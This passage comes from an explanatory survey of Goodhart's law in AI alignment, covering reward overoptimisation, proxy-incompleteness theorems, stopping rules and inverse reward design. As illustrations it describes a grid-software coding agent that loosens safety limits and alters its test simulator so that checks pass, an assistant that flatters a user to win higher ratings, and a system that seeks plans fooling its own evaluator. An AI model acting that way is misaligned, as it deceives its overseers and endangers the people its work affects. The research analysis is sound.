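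The test measured the reward rather than the error, because nobody had a separate measure of the objective. A light-tailed reward makes light-tailed error likely but does not guarantee it. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and both models are small and now old. Classifying a whole reward model as light-tailed or heavy-tailed may also be too coarse. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) lets the shape of the reward's tail vary between prompts.

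If the errors were independent, the apparent light tails should have prevented the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that the errors were not independent, perhaps because the features that earned undeserved reward also made the answers worse. Other explanations are possible, such as heavier tails in the reward models that Gao and colleagues used.

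An example in *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows how much it matters whether a reward model's error is independent of quality. Quality is standard normal. The reward model scores answers perfectly if their quality is below −1 or above 1, but adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to everything in between. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores still go almost entirely to mediocre answers with large positive errors, because answers whose quality is that high are much rarer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives 0 as the limit of expected quality as the score increases. The stated distributions imply a limit of 1, because better answers within the noisy band need smaller errors to reach the same score. Under either limit, expected quality stays bounded as the score increases.

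### Benign, weak and strong regimes

A proxy can become useless for telling the best options apart while selecting on it still improves the outcome. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) therefore track two quantities as selection becomes stricter: the correlation between proxy and objective among the remaining options, and the expected value of the objective for those options.

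| Regime | Correlation among the top scorers | Expected objective |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

Independent normal noise produces the benign regime, in which the best candidates keep improving as a group. Their scores are nearly the same, though, so the remaining differences are a poor guide to which candidate is better, as with Strathern's upper-second degrees.

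The terms "weak" and "strong" come from El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, but their definitions differ from those in the table. They call the effect weak when the correlation falls to zero and strong when it becomes negative. In one of their cases, the objective is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the independent error follows a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution like the 1/x³ example. As selection increases, the expected objective rises, then falls back to 0.5, its value without selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this strong because a higher score predicts a lower objective among the top scorers, but it is weak by the table's definitions because the objective never approaches zero.

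El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how selective one can safely be. For power-law error, they suggest selecting a fraction of at least √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and objective. The smallest suggested selection is therefore about the top half at a correlation of 0.9, and the top 14% at 0.99. For normal noise and a correlation of 0.99, their formula allows selection down to about one in 50 billion before the proxy loses its value. These are rough guides from particular distributions, but they show that a high correlation in ordinary data is poor evidence that a proxy is safe to optimise.

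Optimising a proxy can have much worse results when its error depends on the objective. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected objective falls without limit as selection for high proxy scores gets stronger, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the objective. The error has the heaviest tails for the worst options, so these options make up a growing share of those with the highest scores.

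El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system whose users gradually come to prefer what they have already seen. The measure used to choose the algorithm underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the objective had a correlation of 0.8, yet the candidate that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the objective, when 56,539 was possible. They do not consider such a simple model compelling evidence about real systems.

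Majka and El-Mhamdi studied dependence more systematically, in two cases. When objective and error are jointly normal with covariance c, the multiplier a/(a + b) becomes

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The numerator is the covariance between proxy and objective, so if the two were positively correlated before optimisation, higher proxy scores still predict more of the objective. Dependence changes how quickly the objective improves but does not stop it from improving.

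In the other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the objective is close to zero, its minimum. Selecting on the proxy then drives the objective down to that minimum, which independent error could never do. If the error's density falls as 1/x³, the expected objective when the proxy exceeds a high threshold m is about 1/m². If the tail is lighter, with density falling as 1/x⁴, the expected objective is even lower, about 1/m³, because large errors are confined to even worse options. This constructed example shows that heavier-tailed errors are not always more harmful.

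### Can anyone locate the breaking point in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know beforehand how much optimisation a proxy will withstand. The regime depends on the error's tail relative to the objective's. Developers of general-purpose AI cannot write the objective down mathematically, so they cannot know the error's tail. Because the error can grow in any of the many respects the proxy leaves out, Maier and colleagues consider the strong regime a plausible default. They conclude that there must be a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI.

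El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied two cases with the same power-law error and the same very high correlation between proxy and objective. When the objective was bounded, optimisation became harmful at a selectivity of around one in 256. When the objective also had a power-law tail, the harm began only at around one in four million. Knowing the exact correlation would therefore not be enough to tell which case applied. For another kind of error, their numerical calculations suggest that the objective may rise, fall and then rise again to a new high, so a decline might not mean that the best point has passed. They have not proved this and warn that the calculations may be unreliable.

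But an objective that nobody can write down may still be one that people can check. For problems with verifiable answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for the number of draws at which best-of-n turns from helpful to harmful. Suppose that the reward model's scores are normally distributed, with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ for correct answers, and μ₂ and σ₂ for incorrect ones. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, then additional draws help at first. The highest of n scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations, so the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at about

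n = exp( (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²) ).

A developer could estimate all four quantities from a sample of checked answers before drawing thousands more, but the predicted crossover would be sensitive to small errors in those estimates. If correct answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1, the crossover comes at about 3,000 draws when the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 1.25, and at about 270,000 when it is 1.2. A 4% error in one estimate therefore changes the prediction by a factor of 90. The formula also assumes that scores stay normally distributed far beyond the range of the sample, which is the assumption most likely to fail.

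Another approach is to stop training before the true reward can start to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats reward functions as vectors and measures how far a proxy is from the true reward by the angle between them. Given an upper bound on that angle, developers can stop as soon as further training would reduce the reward under any reward function within the bound. This provably avoids the decline, but developers must know the bound, and they may stop while the true reward could still improve.

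The claim that the breaking point cannot be located is therefore too strong in general. It is plausible where nobody can check a representative sample of outputs or justify a bound on the error, which may well be true of the most ambitious uses of AI. In those cases, though, it also weakens the remedy Maier and colleagues suggest, which is to stop optimisation early enough to leave a safety margin or to restrict the model's capacity. Developers who have no idea where the breaking point lies cannot tell whether either limit keeps optimisation below it.

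## Theorems on incomplete objectives and capable optimisers

If a proxy leaves out something that people care about, an optimiser capable enough to reach the maximum score may sacrifice it. Several theorems describe when this happens and how severe the loss is. Each depends heavily on one or two assumptions, so its conclusion is less general than it sounds.

### Attributes that compete for resources

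In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the world as a list of attributes that a person values, such as a video site's advertising revenue, the diversity of its content and the well-being of its users. More of any attribute is better, but each uses up limited resources and has a minimum value. The person gives an AI system a proxy that counts only some of the attributes. The system then keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

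If this process converges, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Suppose one were still above its minimum. The system could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy, and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the process could not have converged.

An example in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows how this can affect total value. Let x be the time people spend watching and y their well-being (Neth calls them happiness and beauty). A state is worth x + y, and resources limit the site to states where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy is x alone, and the site starts at x = 3 and y = 3.

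| Watching time (x) | Well-being (y) | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 4.30 | −1.7 | 2.6 |
| 4.32 | −5.2 | −0.9 |

At first the system can use spare resources to increase watching time, so the total rises. After that, it can increase watching time only by lowering well-being. Watching time can never reach 4.322, but the system can always get a little closer by lowering well-being further. If well-being has no lower limit, the total falls without limit while watching time barely increases.

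Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this in general. For any proxy that omits at least one attribute, and any level of value, however low, total value eventually falls to that level or below, whatever route the system takes. This holds provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound. The theorem also requires compactness, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. Diminishing returns on every attribute, along with some technical conditions, are enough to ensure compactness.

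The proof uses compactness to show that some state has the highest proxy score among all feasible states worth at least the chosen level. From that state, the system can raise the proxy further by lowering an omitted attribute. The new state scores higher than any state worth at least the chosen level, so it must be worth less than that level. A system that keeps raising the proxy will eventually pass the highest score among those states.

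The theorem depends most on the assumption that attributes always compete. The multitask model also depended on competition, since a bonus did no harm unless the teacher's tasks drew on the same energy. But some omitted attributes help to produce the proxy, and the theorem does not cover these cases. For example, factory owners who look only at output still have a reason to keep their workers healthy, because sick workers produce less.

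### Changes to the model that restore gains

The simplest remedy is to forbid the system from changing anything that the proxy omits. The proxy can then rise only if total value rises. In the example, the total goes from 6 to 6.58. But the system would have to leave alone many things that nobody has listed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to be hard.

The person could also revise the proxy as the world changes. Revision alone guarantees nothing, because a system might destroy a great deal of well-being for a negligible gain in watching time. The only safe choice with such a system is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only as far as doing so raises the proxy.

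If the system is efficient, the person should put into the proxy the attributes on which extra resources currently add the most value. At x = 4 and y = 2, a small amount of resources adds four times as much value when spent on well-being as on watching time, so the person should switch the proxy to well-being. Each such step is certain to help if the system moves slowly enough for the person to update the proxy in time. If the system also leaves omitted attributes unchanged, and the proxy always pairs the attribute on which extra resources add the most value with the one on which they add the least, the process converges to the best state the resources allow.

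Neth objects that this remedy requires the person to know how much each attribute matters in every state. People use proxies because they lack that knowledge.

### Neth's case against maximising a proxy

Neth accepts that maximising a proxy drives omitted attributes to their minimum, but he considers compactness the wrong condition for deciding when this does harm. It is too weak to show that anyone ends up worse off, because a lower bound on the omitted attributes can keep their loss smaller than the gain in the proxy. If well-being cannot fall below zero and the site starts at x = 2 and y = 2, maximising watching time raises the total from 4 to 4.25.

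Compactness is also too strong a condition, since it excludes every measure of value that has a lower limit. Suppose we replace the total x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The ranking of states and the system's behaviour stay exactly the same, but compactness no longer holds. The claim that the person becomes *arbitrarily* worse off therefore depends partly on the scale used to measure value.

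He proposes a condition, Actual Balance, under which fully optimising the proxy must leave the world worse than it was at the start. The condition is that some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. If the minimum is zero, the condition holds for a site that starts at x = 3 and y = 3, because the best feasible state without any well-being has a value of only 4.25. The condition depends on how people rank states, not on any scale.

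This condition is better, but it assumes most of the conclusion. If minimising an omitted attribute would be worse than doing nothing, the only further claim needed is that the optimiser will minimise it. That claim again requires attributes that compete and an optimiser that reaches the maximum. Neth stresses that the result concerns the long run and does not show how soon the harm begins.

Neth poses a dilemma for decision theory, which advises people to maximise a utility function. A function that captured everything of value would be too complicated to write down, but one simple enough to use is a proxy, and maximising it will eventually do harm. He concludes that decision procedures of this kind are often self-defeating in the long run. His examples include cost-benefit analysis and the metrics used in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

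The dilemma is less severe if measuring more is possible but takes resources. In the example, the best feasible state is worth 6.64, while the state that maximises watching time when well-being has a floor of zero is worth 4.25. Finding out what else matters and maximising the true total is therefore worthwhile if doing so uses up less than about 2.4 in value. If it uses up more, the proxy is the better choice, as Neth's comparison of the two options implies.

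Neth also considers a more modest policy of optimising the best available proxy, stopping when things get worse, and looking for a better one. People would need to know only whether value is rising or falling, not how much each attribute contributes. Even this can be difficult to judge, because harm may appear late or have a cause other than the optimisation.

### Whether any proxy is safe from every change of policy

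*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse et al., 2022) considers a much stronger safety condition, that no change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A proxy that fails this condition is called hackable. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and colleagues showed that no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be unhackable, whatever the environment and the true reward.

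Imagine a system that chooses once between three actions, A, B and C.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 3 | 3 |
| Always B | 2 | 1 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 |
| A or C with equal probability | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The proxy ranks the three actions correctly, so switching among the first three policies cannot raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. But switching from "always B" to the random policy raises the proxy from 1 to 1.5 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.5, so the proxy is hackable once we allow random choice.

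The same thing happens in general because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum, with weights that depend on how often the policy takes each action. Each average reward therefore rises fastest in a single direction as the weights change. If that direction differs between the proxy and the true reward, some small change in the weights will raise one and lower the other, and this change is possible when all random policies are available.

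A proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases, where it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or where one of the two gives every policy the same reward. But Skalse and colleagues found that less trivial unhackable proxies exist when the set of policies is finite, because a change of policy that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward may not be available.

This theorem proves that a harmful change of policy exists, but not that optimisation will make that change. It therefore doesn't prove that every imperfect proxy must fail in practice, though people sometimes read it that way. In the example, A has the highest proxy score and is also the best action. If the system starts with equal probabilities and gradually shifts them towards higher-scoring actions, using the exponential formula from RLHF, the true reward rises throughout.

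*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments on how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. The researchers generated small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, in which they knew the true reward. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with a second random reward, and trained policies on it with increasing optimisation pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below an earlier peak. Nearly all the proxies must have been hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, yet about four in five experiments showed no such fall. The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers generated the environments and proxies, so it is not an estimate for deployed systems.

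### The point at which the true reward turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains the falls geometrically. It describes each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies serve as coordinates, so every policy is a point in a region with flat walls. Each reward function is a direction, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction.

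Suppose the proxy points due east and the true reward points 60° north of east. A step of length one to the east raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by 0.5. The policy then reaches a wall that runs south-east. Each step along the wall still raises the proxy, by 0.71, but lowers the true reward by 0.26. If the angle between the two rewards were 30°, each step along the wall would instead raise the true reward by 0.26.

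An optimiser usually meets many walls and changes direction at each one. The researchers prove that if it always takes the steepest available path, the proxy gain per step shrinks as it goes. Its path therefore turns further from the proxy's direction, which makes the true reward more likely to fall as optimisation pressure increases.

If developers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, the geometry also shows when they should stop. They should stop as soon as the proxy gain per step falls below sin θ times what it would be in the proxy's own direction. If the path has turned away from the proxy by an angle φ, the angle between the path and the true reward could be as large as φ + θ. The true reward could start to fall once that sum exceeds 90°, which happens when cos φ, the ratio of the two gains, is less than sin θ.

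In the example, the wall reduces the proxy gain to 0.71 of its maximum. If the developers know only that the angle is at most 60°, the threshold is 0.87, so they should stop at the wall. If they know it is at most 30°, the threshold is 0.5, so they can continue.

The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. If the true reward in the example had pointed 60° to the south of the proxy, sliding along the wall would have raised the true reward by 0.97 per step, but the rule would still have required the developers to stop.

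If the true angle is larger than the developers assumed, the rule may give no protection. The researchers suggest that developers could estimate the angle if they have a costly way to evaluate the true reward, such as expert judgement. The rule also requires measuring how far the policy has moved in this space, which is hard to compute in large environments.

### How much information a safe objective needs

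Better proxies are safer, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derive a minimum for how much people would have to tell a very capable system about what they want. They consider objectives that reward outcomes regardless of how the system brings them about. The designer fixes the proxy, then the system learns how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

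Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by contrasting incompetence with misdirected competence. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward function would rearrange the world to suit that function, and the result would probably have almost no value to people. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between these two levels.

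They illustrate the danger with a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid. Its proxy objective rewards fewer power cuts and code that passes simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but nobody can list all such tricks in advance.

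The minimum number of bits of information that the proxy must contain about the true reward is

(1/a) × [ t·log₂(t/b) + (1 − t)·log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)) ].

Here t is the safety threshold, and b is the baseline value from maximising an arbitrary reward, plus half a standard deviation. The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between two biased coins, which land heads with probabilities t and b respectively. The attainability, a, is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the ways the world might work. The formula uses the outcome for which this chance is highest.

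Marklund and colleagues explain the formula with a simplified case. All outcomes are sorted at random into 1/a groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer does not know which, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome at the top of every group. Without information, the top outcome in a group is safe with probability b. Raising that probability to t takes at least the number of bits in the square brackets, and because the groups are independent, the bits needed for each group add up.

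Suppose attainability is one in a million, the threshold is 0.5 and the baseline is 0.01. The expression in brackets is then 2.33 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photograph. A choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so a designer who relied on comparisons would need at least 2.3 million of them, 23 times as many as Gao and colleagues generated. Collecting that many would be laborious but possible.

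Marklund and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the requirement is prohibitive, because they have a far smaller baseline in mind. They treat an outcome as a complete record of future observations, which might take terabytes to specify, and estimate that the designer would need millions or billions of such outcomes. For the expression in brackets to reach one terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion. A baseline that small is conceivable, since almost all possible records are gibberish. But the bound depends only on the number of bits needed to describe some acceptable outcome, which may be far fewer than the number needed to describe one exact outcome.

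The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so a system that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about a nearly identical one. In a second theorem, Marklund and colleagues allow groups of outcomes that share the same reward, with independence only between groups. Attainability then becomes the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. They argue that this need not be much higher than the chance of reaching a single outcome, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. A capable system could almost always reach some member of a broad group, such as all futures in which the power stays on and nobody gets hurt. With attainability close to one, the minimum in the example drops to about two bits. Whether a safe objective requires an impractical amount of information therefore depends mostly on how far human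 preferences generalise from one outcome to another, which the theorem takes as given.

Another of their theorems, Goldilocks' Law, shows that a poor proxy can still be useful under limited optimisation. However small the amount of information allowed, some proxy containing no more than that improves on the best uninformed behaviour at some level of pressure. This requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. The optimiser maximises reward with a penalty on KL divergence from those policies, much as in RLHF.

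The proof constructs the proxy by adding random noise to a small fraction of the true reward. As pressure increases from zero, the true value at first rises in proportion to that fraction and to how much the starting policies differ in true value, so a small amount of pressure must help. The theorem does not determine how large the gain is or at what pressure it ends. A designer who cannot write down the true reward also cannot build this proxy.

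### Whether trained systems search for the highest score

Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces. They concede, however, that developers usually stop training early and deploy systems with fixed parameters. They add that such a system does not explicitly optimise an objective of this kind, though it might behave as if it did. Neth also notes that modelling AI systems as utility maximisers is controversial, but sets the question aside.

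The alignment researcher Alex Turner bases an objection on this gap. He distinguishes between a system that values diamonds and a system that values a high reading from its internal diamond evaluator. The second has a reason to study the evaluator and look for plans that fool it. The first may use the same evaluator to compare plans, but it does not aim to raise the reading for its own sake. It might accept a misleading plan it came across by accident, but it would not search for one.

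Turner's argument depends on the claim that what an agent has learned affects which plans it thinks of. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman grade the same plans differently, but they also think of different plans, because each has spent years learning about different things. Similarly, training that rewarded a system for obtaining diamonds would make it good at thinking of ways to obtain diamonds, not ways to deceive itself. Turner therefore considers it a mistake to picture an AI system as a plan generator with a separate evaluator that one could swap for another.

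He also denies that training finds the best possible score. A small language model can reach a lower training error by learning from a larger model than by training directly on the data. This could not happen if direct training found the lowest error the small model can reach.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that both of Turner's systems choose plans using a model that predicts or evaluates the plans' consequences. In either case, something has to detect plans that only appear good. He thought an evaluator might do this if it could examine the whole plan and give a low score to any plan that would trick or replace the evaluator. He also thought that searching for the lowest error was a decent first approximation of what training does.

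Shah also asked how training would produce a system that values the right thing. A child meant to value hard work might instead come to value something close to it, such as enrolling in ever harder courses while getting ever worse grades. If developers could reliably instil the right values, the danger would be gone, but explaining how to do so is most of the problem. Turner thought instilling the right values would be easier than building a safe system that maximises an evaluator's output. Shah expected both to be hard, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

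The objection weakens the step from these theorems to trained systems, because the theorems describe what happens when something maximises a given objective, and a trained system may pursue a different aim or none. But a search for high scores can also take place outside the system. Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring answer whatever the model's aim, so it will select an answer that the reward model overrates if that answer scores highest. Training can have a similar effect, since it reinforces behaviour that scored highly by accident as readily as behaviour that deserved its score.

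## Whether a proxy can be tied to a correctly identified objective

Tying a proxy to the intended objective requires that the objective exists, that data can distinguish it from other objectives, and that there is a way to make a system pursue it. Any of these can fail while the others hold. A company might know exactly what its users want and still train an assistant that pursues something else, or it might train an assistant that reliably pursues an objective the company misidentified.

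### Why behaviour does not reveal goals

What people do is evidence of what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied in a 2000 paper, infers from behaviour a reward function that would explain it. They chose the reward function under which the observed behaviour most outperforms the alternatives. A rule like this is needed because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes all actions equally good, so it fits anything a person does.

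If people chose optimally, observing them in enough different environments would identify their reward function up to harmless differences, such as its units. But people make systematic mistakes, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this creates an ambiguity that no amount of observation can remove.

Behaviour can be explained by a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all biases and errors. Observing behaviour constrains only the combination of the two. Any reward function can fit any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour.

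Suppose a man buys a packet of cigarettes whenever it costs less than £14. At least four explanations fit.

| Explanation | Value of a packet to him | How he chooses | Effect on him of a free packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| He enjoys smoking | £14 | Picks the better option | Gains £14 |
| He wants to quit | −£6 | Craving adds £20 to how the packet seems | Loses £6 |
| He dislikes smoking and likes losing money | −£14 | Picks the worse option | Loses £14 |
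| He wants nothing | £0 | Follows a fixed rule | None |

All four predict the same purchases at every price. The first two are both realistic, yet the first suggests giving him cigarettes and the second hiding them. If he tells his doctor that he wants to quit, the second looks more likely. But talking is behaviour too, and he may only want to please the doctor, so deciding how much weight to give his words again requires an assumption about his planner. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) treats this as the underdetermination problem in learning values from behaviour.

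Scientists often choose the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner adds only a few characters to that program, so we can't use simplicity to choose between an explanation and its exact opposite.

Preferring simple explanations also favours empty ones. Anyone who has an explanation can compute the behaviour from it, so the explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. An explanation in which the planner ignores the reward is barely longer than that description, whereas a realistic one must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In the table, the explanation that the person enjoys smoking needs one number and the explanation that they want to quit needs two, so a preference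 for simplicity would select the first even if the second were true.

The results about opposite and empty explanations hold for any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the true account is more complex than the empty ones, because people disagree so much about what is rational, between cultures and even with their own earlier answers. They conclude that inferring goals requires "normative assumptions" about what people value or how they go wrong, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree, so they must already share some of them.

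Some of the assumptions are easy to accept. If we assume that people rarely pick the worst option on purpose, we can rule out the third row of the table. Choosing between the first two rows is harder, because it depends on whether a craving is part of what someone wants.

### What unlimited data leave open

Suppose developers know exactly how people make mistakes and can collect unlimited data, so they can get as many bits of information as a safe proxy needs. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions would still fit the data. They count the remaining ambiguity as harmless if all of these functions lead to the same result in the intended use.

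One way to change the reward without changing the best behaviour is to assign a number Φ to each situation and add γ·Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount on later rewards. The additions cancel along any route because the amount added on entering a situation equals the discounted amount subtracted on leaving it.

Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations, and noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who prefers A to B 73% of the time values A one point more than B, whereas someone who always picks the better option reveals only the order. Suppose A beats B and B beats C. Scores for A, B and C of 10, 9 and 0 fit this order, but so do 10, 1 and 0. An even chance of A or C is worth 5 in both cases, which is worse than B in the first and better in the second. Perfect comparisons of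 guaranteed outcomes therefore may not be enough for decisions that involve risk.

If people can compare any two fragments of behaviour, including an empty fragment that sets the zero point, unlimited noisy comparisons determine the reward for every step possible in the environment. But this result depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form, and real comparisons also contain biases.

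Demonstrations leave a more dangerous ambiguity when a system moves to a new environment. A delivery robot might learn from an expert who crosses a road, arriving safely 90% of the time and crashing 10%. If the true reward is 10 for arriving and −90 for crashing, the average is zero. A reward of −1 for arriving and 9 for crashing also averages zero, so it explains the expert's choices equally well. On a busier road where half of all crossings end in a crash, the average true reward falls to −40, while the average alternative reward rises to 4.

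Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward can be wrong in any way wherever the two environments differ. This holds when the reward depends on how an action turns out and the data depend only on averages over those outcomes. Asking people to compare a safe crossing with a crash would settle this case. Combining data from several environments also helps, but it wouldn't resolve the ambiguity between goals and irrationality.

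### Pointing to a goal instead of copying it

Even if developers knew what people wanted, they would still have to make a system pursue it. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people's values concern things they can't observe directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. These things are variables in people's picture of the world, and an AI system with a more accurate picture might have no matching variable. For instance, someone may want a forest to be healthy, but a system that models each tree and fungus separately may have no single quantity that corresponds to health.

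Asking people doesn't remove the difficulty. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. He probably wouldn't notice it in the pictures, so he would rank that world about as high as one without the genocide, although he would much prefer the latter. The system would point out the difference only if it already treated it as important. In a follow-up, also called *The Pointers Problem*, Abram Demski adds that even a perfect model of human evaluation would select what looks good to people, which can differ from what is good.

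Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways in which a trained system could come to share the base objective. In internalisation, training adjusts the system's own objective until it matches the base objective. In corrigible alignment, the system learns about the base objective as a fact about the world, and its own objective points to that fact. An assistant that had internalised its users' standards would value clarity or politeness directly. An assistant with a pointer would aim for whatever users rate highly and work out what that is from its knowledge of them. If users' standards changed, only the assistant with the pointer would follow the new ones.

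The base objective ranks whole systems, while a mesa-objective ranks the options a system chooses between. The two can't simply be equal, so it's not obvious what it would mean for them to match. One can compare them through behaviour, by checking whether the option the system ranks highest would also score highest in training, but this covers only the tasks someone has tried.

An assistant whose objective was perfectly tied to human approval would still inherit every fault of approval. Suppose a user asks whether his business plan will work, and he would rate an accurate "no" three out of five and a flattering "yes" four. An assistant that aims perfectly at ratings will flatter him, and learning more about him will only help it flatter him better. An assistant that had instead learned to value accuracy, through some failure of training, would serve him better. Developers would therefore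 have to identify what the ratings are evidence of, and then tie the objective to that.

### Whether there is one objective to find

The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner argues in *Reducing Goodhart*, an online series of essays, that people do not have one set of true values that a proxy could fail to match. Discussions of Goodhart's law usually assume that they do. According to the closing essay, *Goodhart*, complete knowledge of someone's brain could still leave several acceptable accounts of what that person wants, and these need not be competing guesses about a hidden fact. In the cigarette example, the man's craving can be described as a desire or as interference with a desire, and on Steiner's view both descriptions could be acceptable. Advice to find and maximise his true values would then be useless, because he would have no single true set to find.

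This is a good objection to using true values as a design target, but a weaker one against the warnings about proxies. Assuming a single true objective makes the designer's task easier, so if optimising a proxy can do great harm even under that assumption, dropping the assumption does not make the proxy safe. A proxy can also fail without a unique standard to judge it by. Every acceptable account of Wentworth's values would rank the world without the genocide higher, so a proxy that ranks the two worlds equally is wrong under all of them.

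The test for harmless ambiguity applies here too, since having several acceptable objectives causes no trouble when they all lead to the same action. Steiner's objection matters most when they lead to different actions, as they are likely to for options far outside anyone's experience. More data would not settle those cases, so someone has to either decide how to choose between the objectives or make the system avoid such options. Many narrower objectives don't raise this problem. For example, whether a program sorts a list correctly does not depend on anyone's deeper values, and an automated test can check it.

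### Treating a stated reward as evidence

A system does not have to take the reward it receives literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a designer's reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. The probability that a designer with true reward R writes the proxy P is proportional to

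exp( β × average true reward, under R, of the behaviour that P produces in training ),

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true reward, given the proxy.

In one example, a robot must reach a target and should prefer dirt paths to grass. Its designer, Alice, never thinks of lava when she writes the proxy, and the training environment has none. The proxy would have worked equally well in training whether she wanted the robot to avoid lava, seek it or ignore it, so the proxy provides no evidence about the value of lava.

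Suppose that crossing one square of lava saves the robot four steps, each of which costs a point, and that the true reward for lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. The short route is then worth −6, 4 or 14 points relative to going round. The average is 4, so a robot that maximises expected reward will cross the lava despite its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot judge each route by the worst of the plausible rewards, so it goes round.

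*Inverse Reward Design* tested its method on simulated maps with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. In one version, the robot had two sensors that agreed in training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that took the proxy literally could head for the lava, while one that used inverse reward design preferred a target on which both sensors agreed. In harder versions, the robot received 50 raw measurements of each square and had no separate indicator for lava, but inverse reward design still reduced the share of runs that touched lava. All methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier whose only categories were grass, dirt and target. The robot that took the proxy literally did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one square of lava for the target. Inverse reward design considered only rewards that were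 linear in the raw measurements, but the behaviour it had to explain was planned on terrain that had already been classified. This made it harder to find a reward that matched the behaviour and to judge how uncertain that reward was.

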